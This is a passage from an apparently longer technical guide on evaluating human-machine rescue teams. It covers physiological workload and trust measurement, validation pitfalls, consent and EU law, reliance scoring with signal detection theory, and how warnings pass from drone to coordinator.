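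EEG software divides the signal into frequency bands. During mental effort, activity often rises at 4 to 8 hertz over the front of the head and falls at 8 to 13 hertz, but drowsiness can also increase activity in the lower band. Smith and colleagues found that their wet-electrode EEG often took the longest to put on and was very sensitive to movement, a serious drawback for a coordinator who walks around a rescue site. Timing is more of a problem with fNIRS, because a two-second decision will be over before the change in blood oxygen peaks.

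### Why one signal fits several states

To a first approximation, the coordinator's heart rate changes by

ΔHR = a × workload + b × exertion + c × fear + d × heat,

where a, b, c and d are different for each person. A single reading can't determine four unknowns. If her heart rate rises by 20 beats a minute, she may be overloaded, or she may have just climbed the stairs.

More sensors can narrow this down. A motion sensor shows whether she climbed the stairs, and a thermometer measures the heat. *Multimodal Physiological and Behavioral Measures to Estimate Human States and Decisions* (Neubauer, Schaefer and colleagues, 2020), a US Army Research Laboratory report, argues for this approach. It treats stress, fatigue, workload, vigilance and trust as hidden states that jointly produce the readings from the brain, heart, skin, eyes and face. It recommends building the known relationships into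 the model, because a neural network that learns everything from data needs many labelled examples, which are hard to collect in military operations. Such networks also generally give no measure of their own uncertainty. The report supports this design with earlier findings, but does not establish how accurate the combined sensors would be on a mission.

An extra sensor helps distinguish between possible causes of a reading only if it responds differently to them. Heat increases both heart rate and sweating, so a rise in both doesn't rule out heat. In *Estimating Systemic Cognitive States from a Mixture of Physiological and Brain Signals*, Scheutz, Aeron and colleagues (2023) set out to test whether such measurements are enough to isolate workload, distraction or mind wandering.

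### The Colorado docking study

Another way to avoid interrupting people is to measure actions that are already part of their job. Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues tested this at the University of Colorado Boulder in *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness* (2023). Fifteen people aged 19 to 32 each completed 12 simulated spacecraft dockings. In each, they spent 50 seconds using a joystick to keep a space station in the crosshairs. When they had time to spare, they pressed a button whenever the ring around a light changed colour, and called out changes in distance and fuel. They then had 20 seconds to choose between two voltages, using a noisy gauge and the recommendation of an autonomous system that was right in nine of the 12 trials.

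The researchers took one measure of each state from these actions. They measured trust by the time participants took to confirm a voltage, workload by the share of the available time that the light stayed on, and awareness by the share of callouts participants made within two seconds of the event. After every docking, participants reported their trust, their workload on the Bedford scale and their awareness on SART. The researchers then tested how well statistical models could predict those reports.

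They scored the predictions of trust and awareness with

Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is a reported score left out when fitting the model, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average score. A perfect model has a Q² of 1, and one that does no better than always predicting the average has a Q² of 0. For workload, they counted how often the prediction came within one level of the report. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for a new trial by someone whose other trials were in the training data, and the second is for a person the model had never seen.

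| Information available to the model | Trust (Q²) | Workload (within one level) | Awareness (Q²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action measure alone | 0.07 / −0.02 | 58% / 56% | 0.06 / 0.01 |
| Plus information about the task | 0.26 / 0.18 | 71% / 71% | 0.53 / 0.51 |
| Plus the person's background | 0.55 / 0.48 | 84% / 75% | 0.63 / 0.23 |

The actions alone predicted very little. Most of the improvement in prediction came from task information, such as trial difficulty and steering accuracy, and from background information such as sleep, reaction time and attitudes to automation. When all of these were available for predicting awareness, the software did not select the callouts, so it would have been wrong to treat a count of callouts as a measure of awareness. Kintz and colleagues warn against treating these measures as the states themselves.

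Background information improved the awareness predictions for people already in the training data but made them much worse for new people. With only 15 participants, such details can almost identify each person. The awareness model included an adjustment of about five points for handedness, but only one participant was left-handed, so the adjustment could describe only that person. If the rescue service fitted a model to its own 15 coordinators, the model might work well for them but poorly for anyone who joined later.

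Even the better awareness figures warrant caution because, as Kintz and colleagues acknowledge, SART ratings also depend on confidence, performance and workload. A model given the difficulty of the task and the steering error may therefore predict the rating without detecting what the person understood. The researchers also excluded the trust data of two participants whose answers hardly varied, but a monitor in real use would have to work for such people too.

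### Predictions for new people

A follow-up from the same university, *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness* (2025), used body signals instead of actions. Ten people supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system while wearing heart, breathing, skin and eye sensors. The main models used only data that would be available in real time and no personal background information, which there is not always time to collect during operations. An experiment on the International Space Station, for example, could not obtain reaction tests and sleep records every day.

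For participants whose data had not set the model's coefficients, Q² was 0.58 for trust, 0.46 for workload and 0.74 for awareness. The typical error is √(1 − Q²) times the error from always predicting the average, so these models reduced it by about 35%, 27% and 49%. These are the strongest Colorado results for new people, but the test was not fully independent, because the left-out person's data had still helped to determine which of the many candidate signals went into the model. As a check, the researchers ran their procedure on random numbers and got an adjusted R², a measure of fit, of 0.15, compared with 0.60 to 0.85 for the real models. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the check doesn't measure how much the figures would fall with ten entirely new people. Awareness ratings also stayed fairly stable within each person, so part of the awareness model's success may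 come from telling people apart.

Smith and colleagues tried to predict a harder target, the answers to their freeze questions. With all six sensors in one model, Q² was 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total score. Giving each sensor its own model and combining the predictions raised Q² for the total score to 0.41, and using only EEG and eye tracking raised it to 0.48. Models trained on shuffled scores did worse than guessing the average, which is good evidence that the signal is real. The researchers doubt that the signal is strong enough yet to guide real-time interventions.

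Every participant appeared in both the training and the test data, so the test did not involve new people. It may also have been a little too easy, because each score was an average over three neighbouring trials, and a test score could share two of its three trials with a training score. Body signals drift slowly, so a model could have used them to match a test score to its neighbour in the training data. The comparison with shuffled scores doesn't rule this out, because shuffling would remove this advantage along with any real relationship.

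Several EEG studies from 2026 address the same problem. *FOCUS* (2026) notes that patterns related to workload vary between people, tasks and settings. *Cognitive Load Estimation Using Brain Foundation Models and Interpretability for BCIs* (2026) uses models already trained on other brain recordings, and reports that one, LaBraM, estimated load across people better than other leading methods. *Assessing Region-Level EEG Contributions to Cognitive Workload Prediction* (2026) looks for scalp areas that remain useful across several datasets, which could reduce the number of electrodes needed. In all three Colorado studies, though, volunteers sat at a simulator or a computer. A rescue coordinator moves, talks on the radio and works in the heat, so the rescue service cannot assume it would get the same accuracy.

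### Why measures of the same state disagree

Suppose the coordinator reports a low workload, but responds slowly to the light and has widely dilated pupils. She may have remembered the quiet end of the exercise and forgotten the busy middle. The light may have been hard to see, which would slow her response, or the room may have been dark, which would dilate her pupils. All three measures could also be accurate, because the questionnaire covers half an hour, the response to the light covers a few seconds and the pupil size covers about one second.

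Measurement noise also limits agreement. If two measures have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, meaning the share of the variation in each that is not random error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂).

Two measures with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 would have a correlation of only 0.59 even if they tracked exactly the same state. A low correlation may therefore mean that the measures track different things, that one of them is noisy, or both. Repeating each measurement under the same conditions shows how much noise could lower the correlation.

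*Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022) recommends using several complementary measures in realistic scenarios, including unusual and mentally demanding ones. For the rescue team, testers should decide beforehand which measure answers which question, so that they can't pick whichever one makes the team look good once the results are in. SAGAT is the better evidence of what the coordinator knew, and the task load ratings are better evidence of how demanding she found the work, so an average of the two would have no clear meaning.

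### Running a baseline and a validation

A heart rate of 80 means little until testers know what is normal for the person. *Mental State Assessment and Validation Using Personalized Physiological Biometrics* argues for personal models instead of ranges for the whole population. The simplest correction is

z = (x − m)/s,

where x is the reading, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of that person's readings during routine work. If the coordinator's routine heart rate is 60 with a standard deviation of 5, a reading of 80 gives z = 4. For a colleague whose average is 78, with the same standard deviation, it gives 0.4.

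Choosing the baseline is the hard part. If testers record the coordinator only while she sits still, the monitor may register any movement or speech as mental load. They also need recordings of her watching the map with nothing to decide, and of her walking and talking on the radio without difficult decisions, in the clothing and heat of a real rescue. They should repeat the recordings on different days, because a baseline taken after a bad night will make exhaustion register as normal. A laboratory method that subtracts the average of a whole shift will not work live, because that average can't be calculated until the shift ends.

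Testers should then vary one state at a time where they can. For example, they might double the number of alerts without changing the amount of walking, then double only the walking. A useful workload monitor should respond strongly to the extra alerts and hardly at all to the extra walking. For the reference measure, testers can combine task load ratings with performance on a second task, since the number of alerts alone doesn't reflect the operator's skill or tiredness.

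Many validations go wrong in how they split the data into training and test sets. Suppose one coordinator has a heart rate near 60 and always rates her workload 3, while another has a heart rate near 80 and always rates it 7. A model trained on some trials from both will predict their other trials perfectly without detecting any change in workload. *Single-Channel EEG-Based Cognitive Load Assessment in Online Learning* (2026) warns that its own results have this weakness, because short recordings from the same person can end up in both the training and the test data. It recommends testing on one person at a time, with all of that person's data left out of training, comparing the model with a constant guess of the most common answer, and repeating the analysis with shuffled labels.

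Testers must exclude the left-out person's data from every step of building the model, including choosing signals and setting alarm thresholds. They should also shuffle the labels within each person, which preserves differences between people but breaks the link with moment-to-moment changes. If the model scores as well with shuffled labels, it has only learned to tell people apart. Testers should also compare the model with one that uses only the number of open alerts. If that model does equally well, the sensors are unnecessary.

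The final test should use new people on new exercises, with the model fixed in advance. Testers should report the result for each person, because the average can be good even if the monitor fails for some coordinators. They will need more than ten people. If they test ten and the monitor works for nine, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all coordinators it works for runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

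### Consent, pressure and the law

A workload monitor collects medical-grade data from an employee that her superiors may want to see. In January 2026, Military Times reported on a $1.2 million study in which the US Air Force and the start-up Neurable are testing whether headsets with EEG sensors can track service members' "cognitive fitness". The study will compare brain activity with performance under different conditions, for example, memory with and without sleep deprivation. The idea is to alert people to significant changes so that they can adjust.

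James Giordano, who directs a centre on disruptive technology at the National Defense University, told Military Times in a personal capacity that any use of such data requires "ongoing, active informed consent". He said people must be able to refuse without penalty, and warned that enforced use could become a basis for controlling behaviour. An Air Force official replied that participants are fully informed and that the laboratory anonymises the data. That covers the experiment, but agreeing to a study is different from agreeing to wear the headset every day. Members of a military unit may feel unable to refuse if their commander recommends it.

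The data can also reveal more than it was collected to measure. According to Military Times, EEG from consumer wearables can show signs of epilepsy or mild cognitive impairment. Sean Pauzauskie, a neurologist and the medical director of the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data, warned that people whose brains don't respond to the training could face discrimination. Neurable says it filters out unneeded data and encrypts the rest. Jared Genser, a co-founder of the foundation, expects better AI to make it possible to trace anonymous recordings back to individuals. Personal baselines increase this risk, because the monitor has to store a record linked to each person.

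Pressure also biases the measurements. A coordinator who fears losing her post over a high workload score has a reason to report a low one. If only confident, well-rested people volunteer, the test will miss those most likely to have trouble. The rescue service could keep individual results from line managers, delete raw signals once they are no longer needed and bar the use of any of this data in appraisals. It could also let anyone who declines a sensor do the same job, with a second task or ordinary supervision in place of the sensor.

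European law restricts the monitoring of civilian teams. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face, voice or heartbeat. Under the Act's recitals, emotions include anger, shame and satisfaction, but not physical states such as pain and fatigue, so detecting fatigue in pilots and drivers isn't emotion recognition. A monitor that warns of a coordinator's drowsiness to prevent an accident is therefore probably lawful under Article 5.

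It is less clear whether the ban covers other states. Workload and situation awareness are not on the recitals' list of emotions, but a system that labels the coordinator "anxious" from her heart rate would need the safety exception. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets that exception narrowly and does not extend it to general monitoring of stress at work. A tester may ask the coordinator to rate her frustration on the NASA Task Load Index, but an AI model that predicts the same rating from her face or pulse could fall under the ban.

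## Measuring trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, so testers can measure it by asking the coordinator how much she trusts the drone. They can measure her reliance by recording what she does with its recommendations. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human‑AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes trust as a large influence on reliance but not the only one. For example, the rules may require a coordinator to check an alert even when she believes it.

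If the assurance case claims that the operator will stop wrong decisions, testers have to observe what she does. Her reported trust can help explain that behaviour. It may also point to a problem that hasn't appeared yet, such as her intention to stop using the drone after the trial.

### What the questionnaires ask

Most trust questionnaires ask about one particular machine, though some ask about technology in general.

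| Questionnaire | What people rate | When testers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist for Trust between People and Automation | 12 statements about a system, from 1 to 7 | After a trial |
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI, short form | 14 items on how much of the time a robot behaves in a certain way | Before and after work with the robot |
| Adapted Propensity to Trust in Technology Questionnaire | Their general attitude to automated technology | Before the test, to compare people |
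| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | The machine's competence and its moral qualities, such as sincerity | When the machine's choices have moral stakes |
| A single question | Overall trust | During the task |

Seven of the checklist's 12 statements are favourable (for example, that the system is dependable) and five are unfavourable (for example, that the person is wary of it). Testers usually reverse the unfavourable ratings and average all 12. A coordinator who rates every statement 6 then scores (7 × 6 + 5 × 2)/12, or about 4.3, and one who rates every statement 4 scores 4.0. The averages are close, but the first coordinator may find the drone dependable in clear air and be wary of it in smoke, while the second may have no opinion.

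Some researchers treat distrust as a separate attitude from trust. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites evidence that the two are related but distinct, and recommends finer measures for teams. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, also found that the scales they analysed measured more than one attitude. Testers can leave open whether trust and distrust are separate by reporting favourable and unfavourable ratings separately.

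Researchers often write their own questions or adapt existing ones. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) reviewed studies of people and robots and found that only 20.6% used validated tools, while 23.5% combined different kinds of measure. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers the 12-item checklist, also called the Trust in Automated Systems Scale, warns that changing parts of a questionnaire can easily invalidate it. A tester might drop a statement about deception because it sounds odd for a drone, but scores from the shorter version would no longer be comparable with published ones.

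Consistent answers don't prove that a questionnaire measures trust. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) adapted two questionnaires, one of which had an internal consistency of 0.95 out of a maximum of 1, meaning that people who rated one item highly tended to rate the others highly. The figure could be just as high if every item measured how much they liked the robot. The paper also notes that people fill in both questionnaires after the task, so the ratings may miss changes during it.

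People may also give the answer they think others want. *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the limits of self-reports. For example, a coordinator whose employer has just paid for the drone has a reason to rate it favorably.

A questionnaire also has to be sensitive enough to register a real change in trust. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025), from the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, addresses this problem on the premise that surveys written for trust between people, or for trust in automation, may miss what is specific to human-machine teams. The same proceedings include a corrigendum, which testers should read before they use the study to choose a questionnaire.

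*Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared two validated questionnaires with a single question in a simulated COVID-19 triage task and found all three equally sensitive to changes in trust. That supports using the single question when time is short, but one rating can't show whether the coordinator has come to doubt the drone's camera or its priorities.

### Reported trust and actual use

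A US Army experiment found a gap between what aviators reported and what they did. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 active-duty military aviators completed four trials of a simulation with several simultaneous tasks. Automation was available for four of the tasks and was either 70% or 90% reliable. The aviators filled in the propensity questionnaire and, after each trial, the 12-item checklist.

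Aviators with a more favourable general attitude to automation also gave higher checklist scores, but neither questionnaire predicted how much they used the automation. Their use of it depended more on circumstances. They were more likely to hand over tasks that kept changing, such as tracking a target, and to follow the system's prompts when their mental workload was high. Using the automation improved their performance but didn't make the work feel easier.

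With 17 people, the experiment could have missed a modest link between trust and use. Hartzler, a research scientist at the training company CAE USA, reports an experiment in which people rated their trust in real time and trusting behaviour was more common when ratings were high. The timing of the ratings may explain why the results differ. A rating given after a whole trial covers both good and bad moments, but testers can match a rating given during the task to the decisions around it. Until a questionnaire has predicted reliance in the rescue team's own exercises, testers shouldn't use it to forecast what a coordinator will do.

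### Scoring reliance against the truth

To score reliance, testers need the machine's advice, the correct answer and the person's response for each recommendation. For example, a drone makes 200 recommendations about whether a warm object is a survivor, and 160 are right. Two operators each respond to all 200.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 152 of 160 (95%) | 136 of 160 (85%) |
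| Wrong recommendations accepted | 28 of 40 (70%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| All recommendations accepted | 90% | 73% |
| Correct final decisions | 82% | 83% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.12 | 1.71 |

The accuracy figures assume that every rejection reverses the decision, so rejecting a wrong recommendation produces a correct decision. Operator A makes 152 + 12 = 164 correct decisions and operator B makes 136 + 30 = 166. Both are slightly more accurate than the drone, which is correct 80% of the time.

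The overall acceptance rate doesn't show whether an operator accepts the right recommendations. An operator who accepted 90% at random would match A's rate, but she would accept about 144 right recommendations and reject only about four wrong ones. Her accuracy would be 74%, worse than if she had accepted everything. If she accepted 80% at random, to match the drone's reliability, her accuracy would fall to 68%.

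Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong from the general tendency to accept advice. If H is the share of right recommendations that a person accepts, and F is the share of wrong ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For A, this is 1.645 − 0.524 = 1.12, and for B it is 1.036 − (−0.674) = 1.71. Someone who accepts right and wrong recommendations equally often has a d′ of zero, however high her acceptance rate. If a proportion is exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite, so testers usually add half an acceptance and half a rejection to each group before calculating it.

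B therefore distinguishes right from wrong advice better than A, but is only one percentage point more accurate because she rejects too much good advice. Under the theory's usual assumptions, B could reach about 86.5% accuracy with her sensitivity, the most possible, by accepting about 95% of the right recommendations and 48% of the wrong ones. She would gain from learning how often the drone is right. A is already close to the best accuracy her sensitivity allows, so practice at recognising the drone's errors would help her.

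This advice changes if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If accepting a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, A's mistakes do 28 × 5 + 8 = 148 units of harm and B's do 10 × 5 + 24 = 74. B's caution is then useful, and encouraging her to accept more recommendations could be a mistake.

Even with 200 recommendations, chance could account for the difference in d′, which is 0.59 with a standard error of about 0.36. The evidence that B accepts fewer wrong recommendations is much stronger, since the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 55% to 82% for A and 14% to 40% for B. Testers could learn almost nothing about how well a person catches errors from a short test with only five wrong recommendations.

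### What counts as reliance

Two reports on "reliance" may have measured different things. Ranes and colleagues measured reliance as the share of time that automation was on. They distinguished delegation, when the aviator switched it on unprompted, from compliance, when the aviator switched it on after a prompt. Delegation had the larger effect on how long the automation stayed on. None of these measures shows whether using the automation was right at that moment, so testers must also compare each response with ground truth.

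Agreement with the machine isn't always reliance either. If the coordinator had already spotted the survivor, she would have made the same decision without the drone. In some exercises, testers can ask for her judgement before showing her the recommendation, then record whether she changes her mind. This shows whether the advice influenced her, but it also forces her to think about cases where she might otherwise have accepted the recommendation without checking, so testers should compare these exercises with ordinary ones.

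Testers should also log what the coordinator does before she responds, because a simple count of acceptances combines alerts she accepted after opening the thermal image with alerts she accepted without opening it. A drone that finds nothing makes no recommendation. If the coordinator then sends everyone to the next floor, she has relied on the absence of an alert, so testers have to score the rooms where the drone found nothing as well as its alerts.

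Good calibration doesn't guarantee good results. The National Academies' report cites conflicting findings on this and explains that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine perform well and badly in the same situations. If dust hides a survivor from both the drone and the coordinator, she gains nothing from knowing that the drone is unreliable in dust. The report also notes that it can make sense to rely on a machine that does a task worse than a person would, if this frees the person for something more important. Testers should therefore look at each operator's reliance score alongside the team's results.

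### Delegating decisions with no right answer

Some decisions can't be scored as right or wrong. In October 2025, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and the US research agency DARPA ran trials on whether military medics would delegate triage, the choice of whom to treat first, to AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes scenarios with no correct answer, such as choosing whether to treat an injured attacker or the victim first, or whether to favour someone from a similar military background.

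The researchers first established each participant's priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. They used AI to imitate a lead medic whose priorities either matched or conflicted with the participant's. Participants reviewed the medic's decisions and chose whether they would trust the medic enough to delegate to them. They learned only after the exercise that the medic was an AI.

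Dstl's account gives neither the number of participants nor the results, so it doesn't establish whether shared priorities made people more willing to delegate. Concealing the AI prevented participants' opinions about AI in general from influencing their choices. But it also meant that the trials measured willingness to delegate to an apparently human medic, and the same people might have decided differently if they had known about the AI.

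The rescue team could use this design to study disputes over priorities, but it would need a separate test of competence. A coordinator may delegate to a robot that shares her view of who should be helped first, even if it regularly misjudges injuries.

### Team trust in Army simulators

In larger crews, people have to trust each other as well as the machines. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, looked for signs of both kinds of trust in a simulation of the US Army's Wingman, an armed robotic ground vehicle. Pairs of West Point cadets operated it from another vehicle. One cadet controlled the robot's movement and the other controlled its weapon, while a retired Army gunnery expert played their commander.

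After a practice run, each pair faced five sets of targets that stayed exposed for 100 seconds, then five exposed for 50. The researchers recruited 48 cadets, but absences, technical problems and lack of time reduced the sample to 24, or 12 pairs. They collected questionnaires, gunnery scores, speech, video of the cadets' faces, and heart and skin readings from a wristband.

Ratings of trust didn't differ significantly between the two exercises. Most ratings of readiness, confidence and trust averaged between 5.3 and 5.8 out of 7, but trust in the weapon's autonomy averaged only 4.4 among the weapon operators and 4.6 among the drivers. With 24 people, the comparison had a good chance of detecting only fairly large shifts, of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so a smaller change in trust may have gone undetected.

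Crews that hit their targets faster in the second exercise reported more trust in the weapon's autonomy, with a correlation of −0.627. Schaefer and colleagues call this significant but report a p-value of 0.060, which is above the usual limit of 0.05 and doesn't match the correlation, which should give about 0.03 for 12 crews. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.08 to −0.88, so the relationship could be anywhere from negligible to very strong. It is also unclear whether trust improved performance, since success may have produced the trust.

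*Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle* (Crowell, Forster and colleagues, 2023) compared about 300 physiological and behavioural variables with three trust questionnaires that soldiers had answered after simulated missions. Trust in autonomous systems correlated with variables including heart rate, breathing, pupil size, brain activity and where the soldiers looked. Trust among the soldiers correlated with variables including heart rate, breathing, the emotional tone of speech and how much people talked.

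A search this wide will find some relationships by chance. If 300 unrelated variables were each tested once at the 5% level, about 15 would appear significant. The data also came from repeated missions by the same people. One analysis of pupil size covered 16 missions but only seven crew members, who can't represent soldiers in general. Crowell and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and plan studies that deliberately raise and lower trust, which would be a much stronger test.

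The way a crew talks may be a better indicator of how well it works together than of whether its members trust each other. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, crews that performed better spoke more formally and used more words about perception, such as seeing and hearing.

### Whether sensors can detect trust

If a sensor could detect trust, testers could track it without interrupting anyone. Sarah Hopko and Ranjana Mehta looked for such a signal in *Trust in Shared-Space Collaborative Robots* (2022). Sixteen people did a surface-finishing task with a robot arm while near-infrared sensors measured their brain activity. When the robot was faulty, activity increased in parts of the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and monitoring, and the connections between brain regions weakened. Their later study with colleagues, *Brain-Behavior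 Relationships of Trust in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 38 people assemble parts with a reliable and an unreliable robot, and found that the links between brain activity and behaviour differed between men and women.

These experiments show that the brain responds to a faulty robot, but not whether the response is distrust. A faulty robot also surprises people, makes them watch more closely and may give them more work, and any of these could increase activity in the prefrontal cortex.

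Ranes and colleagues left physiological measures out of their aviation study for a similar reason. They think the available signals measure arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) calls such measures promising but hard to interpret, and relies mainly on questionnaires.

The Wingman results show how hard these measures can be to interpret. Schaefer and colleagues expected high trust to go with a low heart rate, high heart rate variability and low skin conductance. During the exercises, all three rose above their resting levels, which fits neither high nor low trust. The researchers attributed the higher heart rate and skin conductance to alertness and mental effort, and the higher variability to the cadets' growing familiarity with each other. The facial analysis was also hard to interpret, because signs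 of disgust among the drivers in the second exercise went with a more positive reported mood.

The best evidence that body signals can be used to measure trust is the University of Colorado's life-support study, whose models predicted trust ratings from those signals clearly better than guessing the average rating would have. But the models might have relied on signs of effort or stress that happened to vary with trust. Because they were trained to predict the ratings, any weakness in the ratings would also affect their predictions.

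An experiment could separate these explanations by changing trust without changing the work. Testers might give two groups of coordinators the same drone and exercise, but falsely tell one group that the drone had made serious errors the week before. They would also vary the number of alerts to change the workload. A trust signal should differ between the groups even while the drone performs perfectly, and should change little when only the alerts increase. If it changes only after a visible fault or a burst of alerts, it is measuring something other than trust. The testers would have to tell the misled group the truth afterwards, and should run the experiment in a simulator, where nobody's safety depends on the coordinators' judgement.

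Until a signal passes such a test, the rescue team should treat a physiological "trust score" as a reason to ask the coordinator a question, and should not use it to decide how much authority she gets over the robot.

### After an error, and after a year

Trust can change quickly after an error, and people don't all react alike. The National Academies' report describes studies in which highly reliable automation failed and people then fell into two groups with different levels of trust. Differences in their general willingness to trust didn't explain the split well. If half the coordinators rate their trust at 6 after a failure and half at 2, the average of 4 describes none of them, so testers should look at each person's change as well as the average.

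Experiments have often found that a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. A simple model with invented numbers shows what this can do. Let trust T run from 0 to 1. After a success, it moves a tenth of the way to 1, and after a failure it loses four-tenths of its value:

success: T becomes T + 0.1 × (1 − T)
failure: T becomes 0.6 × T

One failure lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.48, and trust then takes about nine successes in a row to recover. If the drone is right 80% of the time, average trust settles at 0.50, where the expected gains and losses balance. A coordinator whose trust changed this way would trust the drone less than its record justifies, even after seeing all of it. Showing her the total number of right and wrong alerts might help more than another demonstration of the drone at its best.

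Testers need ratings from before and after the error to observe such changes. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* used the 14-item scale at five points, with behaviour as a secondary check. In a rescue exercise, a single question or a validated three-item version of the checklist would interrupt the work less. Testers should also track how often the coordinator opens the drone's images before accepting an alert. Her checking and her ratings may return to normal at different times.

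An hour in a simulator can't show how trust changes over months. The Wingman cadets spent only 55 minutes with the system, including five minutes of training, yet their confidence in the team's ability to operate the vehicle rose from one session to the next. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, propose a framework in which trust develops through successive phases of a team's work. The framework combines earlier theory, so it suggests when to measure trust but doesn't predict how fast trust will change.

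For some aircraft systems, there is evidence from longer use. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with US Air Force F-16 pilots from the first year of a study of Auto-GCAS, which takes control of the aircraft to prevent a crash into the ground. The pilots generally trusted the system, partly because of its record of saving lives, but kept a healthy scepticism. Such rescues are rare, so most pilots would know of them only from others. Testers should therefore ask what people have heard about a machine as well as what they have seen it do.

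*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes surveying team members about their robots before a mission and using the results to help plan how much autonomy each robot will have. The rescue service could combine such a survey with its logs to compare each coordinator's trust and reliance with the drone's reliability over the same period. A drop in trust is sensible if it follows a software update that made the drone worse. If the drone's performance hasn't changed, testers should look for another cause, such as a widely discussed failure on a different team.

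Monthly reliance scores would often be too noisy to use. A coordinator who receives ten wrong recommendations a month would need four months to reach the 40 in the worked example, and the drone's software may change in that time. The service can plant additional errors in exercises and analyse each software version separately. The service also has to keep collecting data from people who stop using the drone. Otherwise, average trust could rise over the year only because the coordinators who trusted the drone least had switched it off.

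## Measuring what passes between human and machine

A coordinator can accept, check or reject only the alerts that reach her. If the drone warns of a weak floor and the robot drives onto it anyway, a reliance score won't show whether she dismissed the warning, misread it or never saw it. Testers can find out by tracking individual messages through the channel and recording how far each one gets.

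### One warning, five steps

Suppose the drone detects a sagging floor, and the coordinator should stop the robot before it gets there. The drone has to send a warning, the warning has to appear on her console in time, and she has to notice it, understand it and take the right action. As with stopping a wrong decision, testers multiply the success rates of the steps, each measured only on the warnings that got through the step before. The table uses illustrative rates for 1,000 hazards the drone detected.

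| Step | Success rate | Warnings left | How testers measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 0.98 | 980 | Compare the drone's detections with its transmissions |
| Delivered in time | 0.95 | 931 | Compare the time it appeared on screen with the last moment at which a stop would help |
| Noticed | 0.80 | 745 | Record her gaze, and whether she opens or acknowledges the warning |
| Understood | 0.90 | 670 | Score her account of the danger against the facts |
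| Acted on correctly | 0.95 | 637 | Compare her commands with the action that testers chose beforehand |

About 64% of the warnings lead to the right action. If she noticed 95% of them instead of 80%, the figure would rise to 76%, whereas perfect sending would raise it only to 65%. Raising one step's rate from r to s multiplies the final figure by s/r if the other rates stay the same.

Changing one step in the chain may change the others. A louder alarm might get her attention mainly when she is busy with something else. If she understood only 60% of the extra warnings she noticed, the final figure would be 72%, not 76%. Testers should therefore measure the whole chain again after changing one step.

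The count starts with hazards in the drone's own log because failing to register a sagging floor is a fault in perception. To measure delivery, testers need the time the warning appeared on the screen, not just the time the console received it, because the software may hold the warning in a queue or place it behind an open window.

It is harder to measure when someone notices a message. In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) used a simulated drone mission in which a button lit up when a text message arrived. The recipient had to hold down a key to read the message, so the software could record when it was opened as well as when it was sent. The average gap was 10.5 seconds. Cooke and colleagues gave the gap for spoken messages as zero, but this shows only that speech arrives as it is spoken, since the listener may be attending to something else. A rescue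 console could also require the coordinator to tap a warning to open it, but the tap takes time and doesn't prove that she read the text.

People may also fail to notice that a message is missing. In a later experiment, the researchers planted communication failures to test whether teams would recover. The teams largely failed to notice them because delays are normal in text chat. The researchers didn't report their measure of recovery. Numbering the warnings would let the coordinator's console detect a gap in the sequence. The testers also need the sender's log to know what she should have received.

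Situation awareness questions can show whether she understood a warning. Asking her which machine is in danger and what will happen if nobody intervenes is a better test than asking her to repeat the warning, because she could read back "floor unstable, square C4" without realising that the robot is about to enter that square.

The last step also needs a comparison, since she may have stopped the robot because she saw the floor sagging on camera. In a simulator, testers can withhold some of the warnings and count how often she acts correctly without them. If she does so 25% of the time, testers can't attribute the full 64% to the warnings.

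Small tests give only rough estimates of the rates, and the later steps have the least data. With 50 planted hazards, about 47 warnings would reach the screen in time. If she noticed 38 of these, the 95% confidence interval for her noticing rate would be about 67% to 90%.

### Commands and intent

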